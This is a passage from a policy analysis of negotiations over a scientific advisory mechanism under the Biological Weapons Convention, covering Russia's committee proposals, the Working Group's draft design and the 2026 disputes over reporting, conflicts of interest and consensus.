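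Connecting scientific advice with compliance is not unusual either. In the survey by Revill and colleagues, 38 of 41 respondents thought it important or essential for a science mechanism to address compliance. Revill and colleagues also found a precedent from 1986, when the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts to study developments relevant to compliance. The Soviet Union was running a vast secret weapons programme at the time, which is a reason not to take such proposals as proof of good intentions.

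Russia's supporters can fairly say that the package addresses real gaps in verification, investigation and scientific advice. Other governments could also learn more from the confidence-building measures about defence ministries' work with civilian laboratories abroad. In April, the American delegation asked whether transparency about military work with civilian laboratories was the real concern, and why China was not open about its own. A common form would apply equally to Russia, China and the United States.

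The argument against the form is that Russia designed it to target the United States. A state that does its military biological work at home would have nothing to declare, while the United States would have to list its cooperation with foreign laboratories as biological defence, a description it rejects. Many delegations had already called the allegations groundless, and some statements linked them to a possible retrospective justification for the invasion. Russia could easily have used a completed form as further evidence for its allegations.

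These objections are strong against the reporting form but much weaker against the Committee, which Russia had proposed in 2016 and which resembled the German plan. The Russian Foreign Ministry has claimed that mainly non-aligned states supported its proposals, including the Committee, and that Western countries rejected them for purely political reasons. This is misleading on science advice, because Germany and the Netherlands also wanted a small expert body, and the most prominent doubter, Iran, is non-aligned.

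### What the Conference decided

States Parties could not agree on a final declaration reviewing the treaty article by article, but on 16 December 2022 they adopted a set of decisions. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records their decision "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review and assess relevant science and technology and advise States Parties. They accepted the aim but did not yet create the mechanism. A new Working Group, open to all States Parties and deciding by consensus, was to recommend how to set it up.

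The Conference's decision on science included almost exactly the functions Russia had asked for, assessing developments and advising States Parties, but not the form. It did not use the word "committee" and settled nothing about membership, appointments or reports. A companion decision described a mechanism for peaceful cooperation under Article X as "open to all States Parties". The decision on science omitted those words, so a small body remained possible. In April, North Macedonia had already outlined a combination of an open group and a limited one, and its diplomat Ljupčo Gjorgjinski later led the Conference's consultations on science.

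Russia made less progress on its other proposals. The Working Group could discuss confidence-building, compliance, verification and "possible legally-binding measures", but States Parties did not agree to reopen protocol negotiations. They also did not adopt Russia's proposals for a form on work abroad, mobile units and an expert group on Article VI. They gave the Working Group fifteen days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish, preferably before the end of 2025.

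## Negotiating the advisory mechanism, 2023 to December 2026

The Ninth Review Conference approved a science mechanism in principle and left the Working Group to design it. Russia, which already had a design, submitted a paper to the August 2023 session on the challenges that synthetic biology poses to the treaty, and another that UNODA lists under the same title as in 2016, "Proposal for the establishment of a Scientific Advisory Committee". The title shows that Russia still wanted a committee, although the Conference had not used that word. TASS reported the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov as saying that the committee would analyse scientific achievements and recommend how to apply them with the least possible risk.

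Delegates paid more attention to other papers. According to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023), they referred most often to papers from the United States, Britain and Iran, and many took one from North Macedonia as the basis for the mechanism. Iran, the main sceptic in 2019, was now at least contributing a paper. Britain submitted another paper in 2024 with examples of scientific advances it thought worth reviewing, as CBW Events noted.

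Some delegations still favoured a small committee in 2023, but by 2024 attention had moved to a "hybrid", in which a body open to experts from every State Party would discuss a topic and then pass it to a smaller body. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) tried this out by holding an open online meeting in November 2023 to narrow down the questions, then inviting 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste to consider them further.

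### Russia's conditions

Russia accepted the two-tier structure in August 2025 in a three-page paper on the "fundamental principles" of the future mechanism, *Основополагающие принципы функционирования будущего механизма по обзору научно-технических достижений* (Russian Federation, 2025). The paper described the mechanism as a derivative of Russia's own initiative for a Scientific Advisory Committee. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) had already made a similar claim about the Working Group.

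The mechanism's functions in the paper are the same seven subjects as in 2016, in almost the same order. Russia named synthetic biology and artificial intelligence as fast-moving technologies that call for comprehensive and timely assessment, though it proposed no special arrangements for either. Most of the paper concerns control:

- Governments name the experts, and nobody else has to approve them.
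- The state that nominates an expert is ultimately responsible for that expert's work, so there is no need for "excessive emphasis" on independence.
- The mechanism does everything by consensus.
- Only Review Conferences can renew or change the mechanism, and the annual Meeting of States Parties gains no new powers.
- All meetings take place in person, with interpretation into the six UN languages.
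- Companies, universities and other non-state bodies take part only on terms that every State Party has approved.
- Money comes from the treaty's budget and from donations, but donors cannot choose what their donations pay for.

The second condition is the largest change from the 2016 plan, because it makes the independent experts more like delegates. The condition on donations is better justified, since a few rich countries could otherwise steer the research agenda by funding only the subjects they liked.

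Russia also wanted "four regional groups" to form the smaller body. The fourth is Russia's "Group of One", which other states have not accepted. The Ninth Review Conference only noted Russia's announcement of the group (CBW Events, *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections*, 2023). The European Union refuses to recognise it because it affects how posts are rotated and allocated.

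Russia did not propose how many seats each group would have. At the least, its plan would guarantee Russia a seat on the smaller body, which no other country would have. If the four groups shared 25 seats equally, Russia would hold about six, which other governments would surely reject. As the only member of its group, Russia could also choose its nominee without any other country's agreement. The four-group formula and the rule that nominees need no approval would together prevent a repeat of the blocked nominations of 2022.

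The paper adds that members of the smaller body should come from States Parties "with solid scientific and technical potential". The Russian phrase is slightly ambiguous and might describe the representatives instead. If it describes the states, it is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2022 demand for broad geographical representation and equal rights.

### How the draft mechanism would work

The chair's draft of October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), sets out a mechanism with two standing bodies, the Review Group and the Reporting Committee. Delegates have revised the draft many times since but have kept this structure. In the October version, a year's work would go as follows:

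1. **Topics.** The Review Conference chooses broad themes every five years. The Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them.
2. **Review Group.** Every State Party may nominate one expert, who joins automatically. The group meets for four days and writes a general review of the topics.
3. **Reporting Committee.** A smaller body of experts takes that review, studies the same topics in two three-day meetings, and writes a report with findings and recommendations.
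4. **Temporary working groups.** If a question needs specialists, the mechanism's chair can propose a group of up to 15. It goes ahead unless a State Party objects in writing.
5. **Delivery.** Both texts go to the next Meeting of States Parties.

This amounts to ten days of meetings a year, compared with the 4.5 hours that Russia complained about in 2016. The draft would also add three staff to the Implementation Support Unit for the mechanism, whereas Russia's original plan added none.

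In February 2026, delegates agreed that the Reporting Committee would have "up to 25" members and that States Parties' compulsory contributions would pay for them to take part, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates found it harder to agree on how to appoint them. Under an idea that gained support that week, the mechanism's chair would compile a list from governments' nominations, and the Review Conference would adopt it as a package. The Review Group would therefore meet Russia's demand that nobody should approve nominees, but the Committee would not. A package might protect an unpopular nominee, because a state that objected to one name would have to block the whole list, but it would also let a single state leave the Committee with no members.

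Russia's claim to be the source of this design is partly right. The October draft describes the Committee's members as eminent people from research institutions, universities, industry, and "defence and military organisations", serving "in their individual capacity as independent experts". The wording is close to that of Russia's 2016 paper, although both texts may have taken it from the rules of the chemical weapons board. The draft's temporary working groups and its requirement that observers have the chair's written permission were also in the Russian plan. But Germany had also proposed a committee of about this size, and the Review Group, which had no equivalent in Russia's 2016 proposal, developed from the open meetings that the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries wanted.

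### Who receives the reports, and how often

On 18 August 2026, delegates argued about the Committee's reports, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. One paragraph before them required an annual report from the Committee, and another required a consolidated report in the year before each Review Conference. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, removed some square brackets from the first paragraph, and several delegations realised too late that they had just agreed to send the annual reports to the Review Conference, which meets only every five years.

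Russia was content with this and wanted to delete the second paragraph as superfluous. The United States proposed instead that the paragraph provide for an annual report to the Meeting of States Parties. Britain objected that holding five annual reports until a Review Conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama pointed out that nobody expected to wait five years to approve projects under the parallel mechanism for peaceful cooperation. France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea also wanted yearly reporting in some form.

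Cuba agreed with Russia that the second paragraph was a duplication and would not accept reports to the Meeting of States Parties. Iran wanted the Committee to report to the Review Group, which would then advise the Review Conference. Germany pointed out that if the Committee met after the Review Group in a Review Conference year, the Group might have no chance to consider the Committee's report.

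Russia relied on Article XII and argued that neither the article nor the idea behind it had changed. This argument is weak, because Article XII requires a Review Conference to consider science but does not prevent States Parties from considering it in other years, as they have done since 2012. In 2016 Russia had wanted its Committee to report annually to a meeting of States Parties. It is also hard to see how a report delayed by up to five years could provide the timely assessment that Russia had asked for in 2025.

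The more likely obstacle was the role of the Meeting of States Parties. Russia did not want the Meeting to acquire new powers, and a Meeting that received a report each year might soon expect to act on it. Russia told the other delegations that the American amendment brought the dispute over the Meeting's powers into a discussion where it did not belong.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the Review Group will report annually to States Parties, and the Review Conference will receive a five-year compilation. Niger had suggested something similar during the argument, and the schedule is close to the one in Russia's 2016 paper. The wording also avoids naming the Meeting of States Parties. Iran got part of what it wanted, because the reporting runs through the Review Group. That may prove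 a disadvantage, since the Review Group has a member from every country and could delay the Committee's findings.

### Conflicts of interest

Later on 18 August, delegates discussed a paragraph under which each member of the Committee and of any temporary working group would be asked to submit a statement of conflicts of interest. Russia saw no need for it, saying that it had no such national practice, that the paperwork would be excessive, and that the government appointing an expert should consider possible conflicts beforehand. It also feared that groundless accusations of a conflict could be used to block an expert's work.

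Canada replied that declarations of interest are routine in science and are not meant to punish anyone. The United States added that the most useful experts often have interests to declare, and that governments should know about those interests when weighing the advice. France wanted the paragraph because it did not want the Committee to repeat national positions already heard in the conference room. Australia and Germany thought the paragraph would build confidence, even though it would be difficult to enforce.

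Meyer was not convinced. He repeatedly asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether to blame the expert or the country. Cuba thought nobody could verify the statements. Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who filed a false or incomplete statement. The October 2025 draft had contained a stronger system, in which members with a conflict of interest might have to step aside and the mechanism's leaders could dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct. Germany recalled that earlier wording on the problem had disappeared during the negotiations.

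Russia's fear of false accusations deserves some sympathy. India shared it, citing concerns about politicisation under other treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, and proposed making the statements voluntary. Poland had the best evidence against this fear. Its delegate knew of no case in which a state had abused the chemical weapons board's stricter rule, which even invites members to report one another's conflicts of interest.

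Russia's final argument was that a state's good-faith participation in the treaty is the best guarantee of its expert's integrity. Russia is poorly placed to make this argument, because it has spent years accusing the United States of breaking the same treaty. Panama opposed a voluntary system, and Peru wanted experts to update their statements throughout their terms. The delegates left the question open.

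### The consensus rule

The Working Group has had to decide whether scientists must agree on a report and whether governments must agree on the mechanism's topics, members and budget. Russia wants to require consensus in both cases, arguing that this guarantees that every state's views are heard.

In February some delegations called for consensus reports, but many of them accepted that a report could set out the scientific experts' differing views. The October 2025 draft requires consensus on texts that include minority opinions. It therefore has the same defect as Russia's 2016 rules, because one member can still hold up the text.

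Consensus among governments is the harder problem. Opponents of a strict consensus rule argue that it gives each state a veto, while supporters regard consensus as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy. The dispute overlaps with another over whether the Meeting of States Parties should take decisions between Review Conferences, as some delegations want. They have a strong precedent, because the 2017 annual meeting agreed on a new programme of work after the 2016 Review Conference had failed to do so. If only a Review Conference could choose the mechanism's themes and members, a similar failure might leave the scientists idle for five years.

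Meyer set both subjects aside at the start of the August session so that delegates could make progress on others, but both kept coming up. On 18 August, Russia refused to confirm several sentences about the science mechanism that delegates had already accepted informally, including one on a reserve list of up to ten experts. It would confirm them only when another delegation, which it did not name, accepted a paragraph in a different part of the report. Meyer told Russia that it was the only delegation taking this position.

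On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan secured agreement on two paragraphs about the Committee's composition by leaving out the words "by consensus". In Pakistan's version of a third paragraph, Russia wanted brackets around the whole text because it considered both sentences linked to consensus, while Germany wanted them only around "by consensus". Russia then preferred to return to the chair's earlier text, and Pakistan withdrew its version.

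### American objections

Guthrie wrote before the August session that two delegations, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States was also blocking parts of the text. In February it wanted to remove every reference to equitable geographical and gender representation from the science mechanism. In August Niger proposed that membership should reflect "equitable geographical representation", and delegations from Africa, Asia and Latin America supported the idea. Russia accepted a reference to geography, although it preferred the phrase "equal opportunities" for men and women over "gender balance". Only the United States refused to join a consensus, and it gave no reason during the exchange.

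Pakistan's attempt at a compromise failed because the other side objected. Spain thought Pakistan's wording weakened gender balance, which Spain already regarded as a concession. Uganda, which has frequent outbreaks, said it would be shocked if experts discussed problems affecting the country without anyone to represent it.

The United States also questioned references to legally binding verification and opposed letting donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union, contribute to the fund for peaceful cooperation. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the fund received no EU money. Delegates treat the cooperation and science mechanisms as a pair, so a deadlock over the fund could also hold up the science mechanism.

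### The three designs

The last column combines the October 2025 draft with the changes that delegates agreed in 2026.

| | Russia's 2016 paper | Russia's 2025 paper | Draft mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | 20 experts chosen by three regional groups | An open body and a small one formed from four regional groups; no approval of nominees | One expert per State Party in the Review Group; up to 25 in the Reporting Committee, appointed by the Review Conference |
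| **Independence** | Independent experts; no rule on conflicts of interest | Nominating state responsible; little emphasis on independence | Experts serve as individuals; conflict-of-interest statements in dispute |
| **Reporting** | Annual report to a body representing States Parties; combined report for the Review Conference | Information and advice to States Parties; no schedule | Annual report to States Parties; five-year compilation for the Review Conference |
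| **Consensus** | Required for reports, with minority views "as appropriate" | Required for all activity | Required for reports in the 2025 text, with minority views; wider use in dispute |
| **Funding** | Common budget for one session a year; donations for the rest | Common budget and untied donations | Common budget for regular meetings and Committee members; donations may help fund temporary groups |

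### Before the December session

The Working Group has not yet finished its report. Its last scheduled session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. The latest draft listed in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* is the seventh revision of the August text, dated 27 August. Delegates had agreed on about half of the report by the end of the December 2025 session. By the end of the August session, they had accepted 93.5 per cent of it, formally or in informal talks.

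The percentage is a poor guide to how close they are to agreement. The remaining text covers the consensus rule, the powers of the Meeting of States Parties and trade restrictions, on which governments have disagreed for decades. Everything already agreed is provisional, and any state may go back on it if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the Ninth Review Conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might serve better, perhaps the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

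Even if the session succeeds, the Working Group can only recommend the mechanism, and the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, would have to adopt it. If the mechanism's chair has to compile the list of Committee members before the Review Conference, somebody must appoint that chair before the mechanism exists. Guthrie thinks this calls for a one-off arrangement. Meyer has told delegates that they may need to find ways for the Conference to put their decisions into effect immediately, because some decisions might otherwise have to wait for the next Review Conference, in 2032.
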